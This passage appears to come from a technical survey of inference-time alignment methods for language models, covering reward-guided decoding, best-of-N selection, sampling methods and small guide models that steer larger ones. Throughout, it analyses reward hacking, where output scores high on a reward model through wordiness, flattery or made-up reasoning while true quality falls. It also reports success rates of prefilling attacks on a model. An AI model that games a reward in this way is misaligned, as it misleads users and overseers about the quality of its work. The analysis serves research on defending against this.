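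That is less than a percentage point better than ARGS without the repair. The repair helped ARGS more in mathematics, where it brought accuracy almost back to that of the unsteered models. After training, the reward models' rankings of 50-token openings matched the final preference about 65% of the time, up from 60%.

Better training can't remove the problem entirely. Xie and colleagues argue that token-by-token search would find the highest-scoring response if the reward model always ranked openings in the same order as the complete responses, but this condition is too strict to be useful. Suppose the best of three responses begins with "No", the second best with "Yes" and the worst with "No". To match the order of the best two, "No" must score at least as high as "Yes". To match the order of the last two, "Yes" must score at least as high as "No". The two words must therefore tie, so the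 decoder can't use their scores to choose between them.

Rashid and colleagues also found that even a reward model trained on openings doesn't make the decoder sample from the target distribution over complete responses. At each token, PARGS in effect divides the target distribution for openings of one length by the target distribution for openings one token shorter. The two target distributions don't belong to a single distribution over complete responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch because sampling exactly from a single distribution is infeasible.

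Speed is an easier problem to solve. ARGS and PARGS run the reward model once for every candidate token at every step. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* introduces a reward model that scores all possible next tokens in one call, which cut the average generation time on the Reddit summaries from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. Autoregressive reward models also produce next-token rewards directly, and researchers have used them to combine several objectives.

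### Predicting the reward of the finished response

Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, scores an unfinished response with a prefix scorer, also called a value function, that predicts the average reward of the finished response. An opening that sounds good but usually leads to a bad answer should therefore get a low score.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such a function in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from the base model and scored them with an ordinary reward model. At a response's last token, the function learns to predict the actual reward. At earlier tokens, it learns to match its own average prediction one token later, so information about the final reward gradually spreads back to the start. During generation, the decoder multiplies the prediction for each candidate token by the guidance strength and adds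 the result to that token's log-probability.

This avoids labelling openings as good or bad, but the average reward is not quite the quantity that the target distribution calls for. Under that distribution, the probability of the next token v is proportional to:

p(v | text so far) · E[ exp(r / β) ]

E is the average over the ways the base model might finish the response. Controlled Decoding instead uses exp( E[r] / β ), which averages the rewards before taking the exponential.

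Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 equally often. Controlled Decoding treats them alike because their average rewards are equal. The target distribution favours the second token by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 1 and about 74 at β = 0.2. Controlled Decoding therefore undervalues openings that occasionally lead to excellent responses, and the error grows as steering gets stronger.

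The value function must also make accurate predictions for new prompts. Wang and colleagues couldn't get this to work with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the function on responses to 10,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HH-RLHF. With a Skywork reward model, the average reward fell quickly as guidance strength increased, even at low strengths. With UltraRM-13B as the reward model, performance was more stable, but the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Doubling the training data didn't help, nor did changing the learning rate or network design.

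The same approach did raise Qwen3-8B's average reward on HH-RLHF, from 2.76 to 3.09. ARGS raised the Llama model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Llama model's responses to the test prompts may have differed too much from those in the training data. ARGS doesn't have this problem because it uses the reward model directly.

The paper calls the failure a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding in this setting. That may be too strong, since the evidence comes from one base model and the paper's own implementation. But the evidence does show that a value function can fail even when the reward model behind it is good enough to guide ARGS.

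### Over-steering and reward hacking in the same decoder

Even with better predictions of the final reward, the decoder still depends on the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues therefore treat reward hacking and over-steering as separate problems.

They looked for reward hacking by running greedy ARGS with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts, at guidance strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. GPT-4 compared the steered and unsteered responses to 300 of those prompts. They saw no reward hacking at 0.5. At higher strengths, the average reward went up, but GPT-4 preferred the unsteered response in more than 60% of the comparisons.

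A developer who tracked only the reward would notice the over-steering that Khanov and colleagues found, because the reward eventually fell, but would mistake the Qwen3-8B results for steady improvement. Choosing the weight with the highest average reward, as Khanov and colleagues did, therefore protects against over-steering but not reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with a cap on the reward at each token, so that with a cap of 5, any higher score counted as 5. Caps of 5 and 2 both lowered the average reward, but at the larger strengths GPT-4 rated the capped responses higher than those from uncapped ARGS. With the cap of 2, they found no reward hacking at any strength tested.

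Capping the reward limits how improbable a token it can promote. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, greedy ARGS can't choose a token that is more than e^(wB) times less probable than the base model's most probable token. With w = 2 and B = 2, that limit is about 55. Raising B to 5 increases it to about 22,000, which hardly restricts the choice.

Wang and colleagues also prove that bounded rewards limit the KL divergence from the base model to an amount that grows with B/β, and they cite this result to explain the experiment. But the proof requires both a lower and an upper limit on rewards, and the caps they describe set only the upper one. The bound also applies to each token separately, so at the strongest setting it would permit a divergence of 4 per token, or 400 over 100 tokens. This is far above 10, the value at which Mudgal and colleagues expected clear overfitting. The experiment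 is better evidence for capping than the bound, though it covers only one base model and one dataset.

### Reshaping rewards within a bound

Capping prevents the decoder from distinguishing a good response from an excellent one if both exceed the cap. With Qwen3-8B on a dataset of Reddit preferences, a cap raised the average reward of ARGS from 3.26 to 3.29 but lowered that of Controlled Decoding from 3.10 to 2.96. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to assign rewards within a fixed range.

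They were also concerned that staying close to the base model preserves its biases. In their example, the base model strongly favours a left-leaning answer over the neutral one the user wants. The numbers match the earlier calculation with two responses, so steering at β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%. Replacing the user's own values with rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. This is the same as tripling the guidance strength when there are only two answers, but with more answers, reshaping the rewards can have effects that a single strength setting can't reproduce.

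Wang and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The reward provider chooses rewards between 0 and B to maximise the average value to the user of the model's responses, and the language model then adopts the corresponding target distribution. The provider's best strategy is to give the full reward B to every response whose value exceeds a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that the steered model then achieves, because moving probability to a response raises the average only if that response is better than the average.

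A sharp threshold makes small errors in the scores matter a great deal, so in practice they use a smooth curve:

shaped reward = B · σ( α (r − m) )

Here r is the original reward, m is the threshold for the prompt, and α controls how steeply the shaped reward rises around m. The Controlled Decoding version estimates m from ten sampled responses per prompt before training the value function. The ARGS version calculates m from the ten candidates at each token. The reward model scores each candidate as if the response ended there, so this version still depends on scores for unfinished text.

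The shaped rewards raised the average original reward in all six comparisons with ordinary ARGS and Controlled Decoding. For ARGS, the gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. Diversity and coherence hardly changed, and GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as the old ones in 59.3% to 75.3% of cases. The shaped rewards also raised the average reward for ARGS with the larger Gemma-2-27B, from −6.80 to −6.31.

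These comparisons don't show that reshaping prevents reward hacking under strong guidance, because Wang and colleagues ran every method at the guidance strength where the ordinary method performed best before over-steering or hacking began. For several of these settings, they report bounds between 10 and 15, much looser than the cap of 2 that prevented hacking in the earlier test. They also found that combining a high bound with a steep curve made results worse, so developers still have to tune both.

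Shaping also assumes that the original reward measures what the user values. To test this, Wang and colleagues scored some responses with a reward model that hadn't guided them. When a Llama-based Skywork model guided ARGS, shaping raised the score given by a Qwen-based Skywork model from 3.20 to 3.40. When the Qwen-based model was the guide and UltraRM-13B the evaluator, the gain was only 0.06. The Qwen-based model and UltraRM-13B ranked 40.3% of response pairs differently and gave the highest score to the same response out of ten for only 19.7% of prompts. With so little agreement, steering harder toward one model's reward can do little to raise the other's.

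## Picking the best of many finished responses

Token-by-token steering goes wrong partly because the reward model has to score unfinished text. Best-of-N avoids this problem by keeping the highest-scoring of N complete responses, which are the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Best-of-N rarely produces broken text, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base model. A response can be selected only if at least one of the N draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the base model. If the base model garbles one response in 10,000, best-of-16 returns garbled text at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the reward model gives garbled text the highest scores.

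### How a fluent winner can be worse

This limit gives little protection against flaws that are common in fluent text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several that reward models tend to overrate, including wordiness, flattery and made-up reasoning, which can get the same score as a valid proof.

Suppose 99% of responses have a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% have a quality of 0, but the reward model gives them the top score of 1. An overrated response is selected whenever the pool of N responses contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

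| N | Chance of an overrated response in the pool | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Up to about ten samples, the benefit of choosing among more good responses outweighs the risk of drawing an overrated one. By 100 samples, the average quality is lower than with no selection, even though the average score has kept rising.

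### How far selection moves the output

The first section gave an upper bound on best-of-N's KL divergence from the base model:

log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, we can rank all the base model's possible responses by score and let u be the share that score below a given response. That response wins only if the other N − 1 draws score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning responses, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

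The KL divergence is about 0.6 at N = 4, 3.6 at N = 100 and 8.2 at N = 10,000. It grows slowly because doubling N adds at most 0.69. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to reach Mudgal and colleagues' overfitting threshold of 10. But in the example above, selection did more harm than good at a divergence of only 3.6, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee that quality hasn't dropped.

The formula is exact only if no two responses tie and each one is vanishingly unlikely. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note that several analyses assume this of language models, and that the results are reasonably tight when individual responses are improbable. For very short answers, the formula overstates the divergence. In the first section's two-response example, the divergence can't exceed 2.30 at any N, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100.

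### Why gains rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), the standard reference on this pattern, Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguished the proxy reward, which guides selection, from a "gold" reward that represents true quality. They found that the gain in reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that optimising too hard for the proxy eventually lowered the gold reward, a form of reward hacking often called over-optimisation.

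Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as a method's strength setting, such as N, is raised. Their theorem covers methods that have only one such setting, where raising it steadily shifts probability toward responses with higher proxy scores. They assume that the true reward is bounded and never negative, and they rescale the proxy scores so that the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

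This theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true reward to rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Reward hacking is therefore inevitable only for some patterns of proxy error, as in the example above, where the worst responses get the highest scores.

The theorem seems to need another condition. Suppose quality is 1 for the lower half of responses by proxy score, 0 from there to the 90th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th percentile and 0 above that. The average quality of the selected response is 0.60 with one sample, 0.40 with three, 0.99 with 100 and almost 0 with 100,000. Average quality changes direction twice, although best-of-N and the true reward meet the stated assumptions. For best-of-N, the theorem's conclusion does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be true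 of many reward models, but a developer would have to check.

### Coverage and the cost of more samples

The number of samples worth drawing also depends on how often the base model writes good responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, C, which compares the base model with an ideal model that writes high-quality responses. C is the ideal model's probability of a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the ideal model's responses. It is larger when good responses are rarer. For example, if the ideal model returns only the best 2% of what the base model writes, C is 50.

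Their main theorem on best-of-N limits its regret, which is how far its average true reward falls short of the ideal model's. It assumes that the samples are independent, that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum, R, and that N is large enough relative to C. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is:

regret ≤ R · C / N + √N · ε

Here ε measures the reward model's error. It is the square root of the average squared error over the base model's ordinary responses.

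The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because selection can make any response up to N times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to N and the typical error by up to √N. In the example with overrated responses, ε is 0.1, so the second term is 0.2 at N = 4. At N = 100 it reaches 1, the full range of quality, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

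Huang and colleagues proved that, however N is chosen, there are cases in which best-of-N's regret is at least roughly ε^(2/3), while the limit for the best possible method is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, and ignoring other factors, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001. These worst cases were built so that the reward model's errors fall on rare responses, and they don't show how often real reward models behave this way. Best-of-N can come close to the best possible rate if no single response is much more likely under the ideal model than under the base model.

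Huang and colleagues saw the predicted decline with several base models. On GSM8K, with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward stayed high.

### Pessimistic and softened selection

In best-of-N, N controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each response the following weight:

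weight = max( 0, (score − c) / β )

The developer chooses β, and a larger value means more caution. The program draws N responses and uses them to calculate the threshold c that makes their weights average 1. It then draws new responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

The weight rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in the target distribution in the first section, so extreme scores have less influence. In the example above, setting β to 0.1 gives a top-scoring response a weight of about 4.4. Overrated responses then make up 4.4% of the output, and the average quality is 0.82, about the same as for best-of-10. Drawing more samples only makes the program follow these weights more closely. But a badly chosen β can still lower quality. At β = 0.001, the top weight is about 36, and average quality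 falls to 0.63.

According to Huang and colleagues' second main theorem, this method's regret matches the best possible rate with the right β and enough samples. The right β depends on coverage and on the reward model's error, which developers usually don't know. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy did not decline as N grew. The theorem doesn't rule out every decline, since a method that does better than its guarantee at small N can get worse as N grows and still meet the guarantee.

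Soft best-of-N draws a pool of responses as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. With λ fixed, drawing more samples brings the output closer to the model's original distribution reweighted by e^(λ · score), so the selection doesn't keep getting stronger as the pool grows.

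Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples and keeps the best. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward. It can therefore substitute for sampling from the target distribution and takes less compute, but it approximates the target for the proxy reward, so it needs tuning too.

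Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, HedgeTune, uses responses with both proxy scores and true rewards to find the setting at which true reward peaks. It found the peak for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-N with few samples, no value of λ reached the peak, so HedgeTune returned the best available value. They report that the tuned methods did significantly better than standard best-of-N with little extra computation. However, true rewards may be expensive to obtain, and the procedure relies on true reward having a single peak as the setting changes.

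### Sampling in place of search

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) attributes best-of-N's decline to its lack of a fixed target. If rewards roughly follow a bell curve, best-of-N resembles sampling from the target distribution with a β that shrinks approximately as 1/√(2 log N). Increasing N therefore also strengthens the guidance.

Their method, QAlign, fixes β in advance. It starts with one response from the base model and repeats the following steps:

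1. Choose a random position in the current response.
2. Have the base model rewrite everything from that position onward.
3. Accept the new version with probability min( 1, e^((new reward − old reward)/β) · old length / new length ), and otherwise keep the old one.

A better-scoring rewrite of the same length always replaces the old response. One that scores 1 point lower still has a 37% chance of replacing it at β = 1. Over many steps, the responses come to follow the target distribution for the chosen β. The method doesn't require the model's weights or logits.

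QAlign then chooses a final answer by majority vote among the responses. For open-ended tasks, it picks the response that shares the most wording with the others.

Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for mathematics and used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-N initially had a lower error rate than QAlign, but its error rate later rose as they generated more solutions, up to 4,096 per problem, while QAlign's kept falling.

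The next experiment used a general-purpose reward model with Tülu3-8B-SFT and 1,024 responses per question. The table also includes majority voting, which ignores rewards, and weighted voting, which gives high-reward responses more votes. The last row shows results for a version of the model that developers retrained on preferences with a method called DPO.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
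|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 74.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 59.3% | 53.5% |
| Weighted voting | 53.0% | 85.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 59.2% |
| Majority voting | 49.4% | 86.3% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 72.6% | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| DPO model with majority voting | 55.8% | 87.9% | 45.4% | 62.7% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-N probably comes from voting. Majority voting alone beat best-of-N by 8.8 points on average, and QAlign added another 4.8. The large fixed sample size also hurts best-of-N, whose accuracy had started to decline at a smaller budget. Even so, best-of-N beat using a single response. Faria and Smith report that QAlign improved average accuracy by 57% over a single response, which implies that a single response scored about 43%.

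### Gradient guidance at uncertain tokens

Better selection can't help if none of the candidate responses is good. This often happens in a prefilling attack, where an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and makes the model continue it. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* introduces GGRO, a method that changes the candidates themselves.

GGRO measures the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. When entropy exceeds a threshold, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token and inserts it into the text. The base model then continues until entropy exceeds the threshold again. GGRO can generate several versions of each segment this way and keeps the one with the highest reward.

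With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefilling attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time without steering, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. GGRO's other gains over best-of-64 were smaller. On MMLU-Pro's difficult knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 54.0%, and a judge's average helpfulness score rose from 8.67 to 8.75. With a smaller Llama model and a weaker reward model, the two methods tied on helpfulness, and attacks still succeeded 59.4% of the time under GGRO.

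The extra safety raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests to 3.6%, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64. One refused request was for Minnie Mouse's home address. The unsteered model's refusal rate was higher still, at 6.0%.

The gradient mattered most for safety. Without it, attacks on the larger model succeeded 38.0% of the time instead of 26.0%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Always inserting the gradient's top-ranked token worked better than sampling from its candidates, because sampling often introduced incoherent or unlikely tokens. Best-of-N doesn't have this risk, since only GGRO can insert tokens that the base model would hardly ever write.

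GGRO also appeared more resistant to reward hacking than best-of-N. As the number of samples rose from 2 to 48, best-of-N's accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily from one to eight rounds of refinement. However, GGRO considers only a few candidates per segment, so the test may have stopped before over-optimisation began. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, GGRO took 367 minutes and best-of-64 took 1,293. On shorter dialogue responses, GGRO was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

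### Combining several judges

Averaging several reward models should help if they overrate different responses. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that the true reward of a model steered by the average of n reward models approaches what perfect scores would give as n increases. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

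The proof assumes bounded rewards and independently drawn reward models whose errors average to zero for every response. These assumptions exclude the most worrying case, where the reward models share a bias that averaging won't remove. They will probably share one if, for example, they all learned from people who prefer long answers. Earlier experiments are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but according to the subtitle of Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2024), they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

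A simple model in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* shows how shared errors limit the benefit of using more judges. Suppose each judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and its evidence for the right one follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One judge is right about 84% of the time. Four independent judges who pool their evidence are right 98% of the time. If the correlation between their evidence is 0.5, four judges are right only 90% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 92%.

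The same paper combines judges with weights fitted to questions with known answers. It also adds tempering, which raises the base model's probability for each response to a power, α. Values above 1 make the base model's preferences count for more. With one reward model, the tempered target is proportional to:

p(y | x)^α · exp( β · r(x, y) )

In this formula, a larger β means stronger steering.

The first experiment used image-based science questions from ScienceQA and an artificial reward model with adjustable accuracy. The base model answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always chose its most probable answer. The fitted combination generally beat both the base model and the reward model used alone. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, fitting gave it a negative weight, so a higher reward counted against an answer. In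 the same range, a version without tempering or negative weights, which the paper equates with HedgeTune, gave the reward model no weight.

A second experiment pooled four small language models as judges of GSM8K solutions and fitted the weights on 200 problems. When Gemma-3-1B wrote the solutions, the best version of best-of-N averaged 59.4% accuracy, and choosing the solution with the highest weighted score averaged 62.8%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, the figures were 84.5% and 84.3%. Pooling therefore added little when the model writing the solutions was already better than most of its judges. Both experiments used questions with checkable answers, which makes true rewards for fitting much easier to find than they would be for a quality such as tact.

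### Best-of-N near the theoretical limit

Best-of-N's decline doesn't mean that it finds high scores inefficiently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any method can reach at each KL divergence from the base model. This curve is called the reward-KL frontier, and the target distribution from the first section lies on it. They proved that the target distribution's average reward exceeds the base model's by β times the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions, one in each direction.

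In the first section's example with two responses, steering at β = 1 raises the average reward from 0.10 to 0.23. The two divergences, about 0.07 and 0.06, add up to this gain of 0.13. This exact result replaces the square-root rule, which later work had proved only as an upper limit for certain reward distributions.

To estimate the frontier, Monteiro Paes and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses per prompt from Pythia-1B for Reddit summaries and Zephyr-7B for safety prompts. Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier as N ranged from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that retrain the model, fell far short of it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. These results cover only two tasks and fairly small models. Best-of-N also achieves its efficiency by generating N responses every time someone uses it.

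This finding is compatible with reward hacking because the experiment measured the same reward that guided selection. A method on the frontier gets as much of that reward as possible for its KL divergence, including any reward given by mistake. Under the target distribution, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its weight by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor. In the example with overrated responses, best-of-100 would look almost perfect on a plot of score against KL divergence because its average score is 0.996 out of 1, but its average quality is only 0.36.

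## Letting another model supply or reweight tokens

ARGS, GGRO and best-of-N rely on a reward model's scores, while other methods use a second language model as the guide. Developers often release a large pretrained model together with small chatbots, and a decoder can combine the large model's knowledge with a small chatbot's ability to follow instructions. Small reward models can also guide large base models, but a chatbot can propose tokens as well. DExperts needed two small models trained for the purpose, whereas the methods below mostly use existing models.

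The first two methods, Nudging and BlendIn, steer base models not trained to follow instructions. Their evaluations mainly measure safety and accuracy on questions with known answers, rather than fluency.

### How Nudging divides the work

Earlier work found that instruction training changes a model's predictions at only a few positions, often where a phrase such as "Sure" or "Let's" sets up the answer. Building on this work, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *Nudging* that base models and their instruction-tuned versions disagree most where the base model is uncertain. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, its chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. The base model's top-token probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the two models clearly disagreed.

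Nudging turns this finding into a rule. The base model writes until its top token's probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The guide then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. If the guide's preview of the next few tokens reaches the end of the answer, the program adds that ending and stops.

The guide supplies whole words because the model it guides can turn a fragment into an unintended word. When the guide supplied only the token "Sure", Llama-2 often completed it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

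Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The table shows average accuracy.

| Base model and guide | Base model alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Instruction-tuned version of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, guided by 7B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B, guided by 2B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
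| OLMo-7B, guided by 1B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

In every family, the pair did better than either model alone and about as well as the large instruction-tuned model. The guide typically supplied only about 10% of the tokens. With Llama-2-70B, Nudging cost about 15% more than running the base model alone. Nudging also worked with models from different families. Llama-2-7B-chat alone solved 25.5% of GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-27B alone solved 6.7%, but together they solved 65.3%.

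The base models' low scores partly reflect how the benchmarks measured accuracy. For mathematics, the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer. In several published examples, Llama-2-70B answers a question and then invents more questions, so the last number may come from one of the invented questions. With in-context learning, using three sample exchanges in the prompt, Gemma-2-27B solved 70.2% of GSM8K problems, close to the 74.6% it solved with Nudging. Much of the gain on that benchmark therefore probably came from getting the base model to answer in a suitable format and stop. Across all 11 benchmarks, Nudging had a larger lead over in-context learning, 70.3% to 59.8%.

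Fei and colleagues also describe failures, including one where a user asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70B alone began with "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" before getting stuck on "yawning". With Nudging, its response introduced such a sentence but then gave "You are a helpful assistant." The guide's opening had led the model away from a task it could partly do alone.

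A guide model can also score higher alone than when it guides a larger model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems by itself but only 68.5% when guiding Llama-3-70B. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the small model's extra training in skills such as mathematics, which the large base model had not received.

### Pairs that do worse than the base model alone

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging more widely, with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It paired each of three guides of one to two billion parameters with each of three base models of eight or nine billion, and ran all nine pairs on six benchmarks.

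Some pairs improved greatly. With a Gemma guide, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 48 percentage points. Others did worse than the base model alone. Qwen3-1.7B failed as a guide for the larger Qwen model on all six benchmarks, so pairing models from the same family didn't guarantee success.

Gan and colleagues then compared each pair's score with its intervention rate, the share of tokens that the guide supplied. Pairs with higher rates tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests factual accuracy) and XSTest (which tests safety behaviour). Scores generally suffered when the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens, though the threshold varied by benchmark.

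They first suspected that the models' vocabularies were the cause. A guide might suggest a token so unlikely under the base model that the model can't continue sensibly from it. To check, they measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. This overlap did not predict scores on any benchmark, and neither did a stricter measure.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only nine pairs per benchmark, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. The test could therefore have missed a moderate effect of vocabulary. The small sample also makes the correlation with intervention rate imprecise.

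### Whether bad suggestions cause more interventions

Gan and colleagues explain the correlation as a chain reaction. An unreliable guide suggests a wrong token, which leads the text into error and makes the base model uncertain again, so the same guide is called on for another token. In their example, the guide writes a plus sign where a calculation needs a minus. It supplies 28% of the tokens and the answer is wrong, whereas a reliable guide supplies 12% and the answer is right.

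Hard questions or weak models could produce the same correlation without a chain reaction. A base model with little knowledge of a subject will often be uncertain and often wrong, regardless of the guide's suggestions.

Some results in *To Intervene or Not* help separate these explanations. Within each benchmark, every pair answered the same questions, so the questions can't explain why some pairs had higher rates than others. The results on the full test sets also include one base model, Gemma-2-9B, paired with two different guides.

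| Benchmark | Tokens supplied by Llama guide | Score with Llama guide | Tokens supplied by Qwen guide | Score with Qwen guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0% | 59% | 23.5% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 16.6% | 48% | 30.9% | 44% |
| XSTest | 22.9% | 90% | 35.4% | 47% |

Only the guide changes between these results, so the guide must affect how often the base model becomes uncertain. This fits the chain reaction, but it doesn't show that wrong suggestions are the cause. Qwen's phrasing might be less familiar to Gemma and leave it uncertain even after a correct word, while Qwen's mistakes lower the score separately. The XSTest score of 90% with the Llama guide shows that a pair can perform well even above the 20% level.

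Gan and colleagues also tested whether the number of interventions causes the damage, by rejecting all suggestions once the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens. On 100 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell for all four pairs tested. It fell from 54% to 46% when Qwen guided Gemma, and from 27% to 25%, a difference of only two problems, when Qwen guided Llama. The blocked suggestions therefore seem to have helped more than they hurt, even when they came from Qwen.

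The cap also lowered accuracy from 67% to 58% when Llama guided Gemma, although that pair's average intervention rate was already below 15%. So the cap must have taken effect within individual answers, perhaps near the beginning, where one suggestion is a large share of the text so far.

Another test is to change Nudging's threshold, which changes the number of interventions while the models and questions stay the same. Fei and colleagues found that the guide supplied more tokens at higher thresholds, but performance was fairly stable between 0.2 and 0.5, so extra interventions in that range did little harm to the pairs they tested. Those pairs had mostly worked well, however, so the result may not apply to a bad guide.

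A direct test of the chain reaction would insert a right or a wrong token at the same point in many answers, then count the later interventions. Gan and colleagues don't report such a test. The intervention rate can still be a useful warning sign, because developers can measure it on a small sample before running a full benchmark.

### Malformed words and buried answers

Switching between models can also damage the text. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) warns that two models may split words into tokens differently, so switching partway through a word can produce malformed words or broken punctuation. Its decoder has a single model write each whole word, much as Nudging does. A benchmark that checks only the numerical answer wouldn't detect a misspelling elsewhere in the solution.

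*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) found that the kind of guidance Gan and colleagues studied can also suppress the token that ends a response when applied to models specialised in particular subjects. A model might then solve a mathematics problem but keep writing after the answer. With guides from a different model family, the suppression rate ranged from 0% to 99%, and nothing reliably predicted which pairs of guide and model would have the problem. Guides from the same family suppressed the token much less often. Scoring accuracy from the end of a response would count a correct answer as wrong if the model kept writing after it.

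### Weighting the guide by its confidence

Nudging always accepts the guide's word when the base model is uncertain, even if the guide is just as uncertain. Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn, which averages the two models' probabilities at these positions. The guide's weight is:

α = p_guide / (p_base + p_guide) + 0.1 · P_base(guide's top token)

Here p_base and p_guide are the probabilities that each model gives its own top token. The last term slightly increases the guide's weight when the base model also considers its suggestion plausible. BlendIn limits α to between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest value of:

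α · P_guide(token) + (1 − α) · P_base(token)

Suppose the base model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and the guide's top token 0.2, while the guide gives its own top token 0.6. The guide's weight is then 0.6 / 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.69, and its top token has a blended probability of about 0.47. If the guide gives the base model's top token 0.1, that token's blended probability is only about 0.16, so BlendIn makes the same choice as Nudging.

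The two methods differ when the guide is less certain. Suppose the base model gives its own top token a probability of 0.38 and the guide's top token 0.05, while the guide gives them 0.30 and 0.35. Then α is about 0.48, and the base model's top token wins by about 0.34 to 0.20, whereas Nudging would have used the guide's top token.

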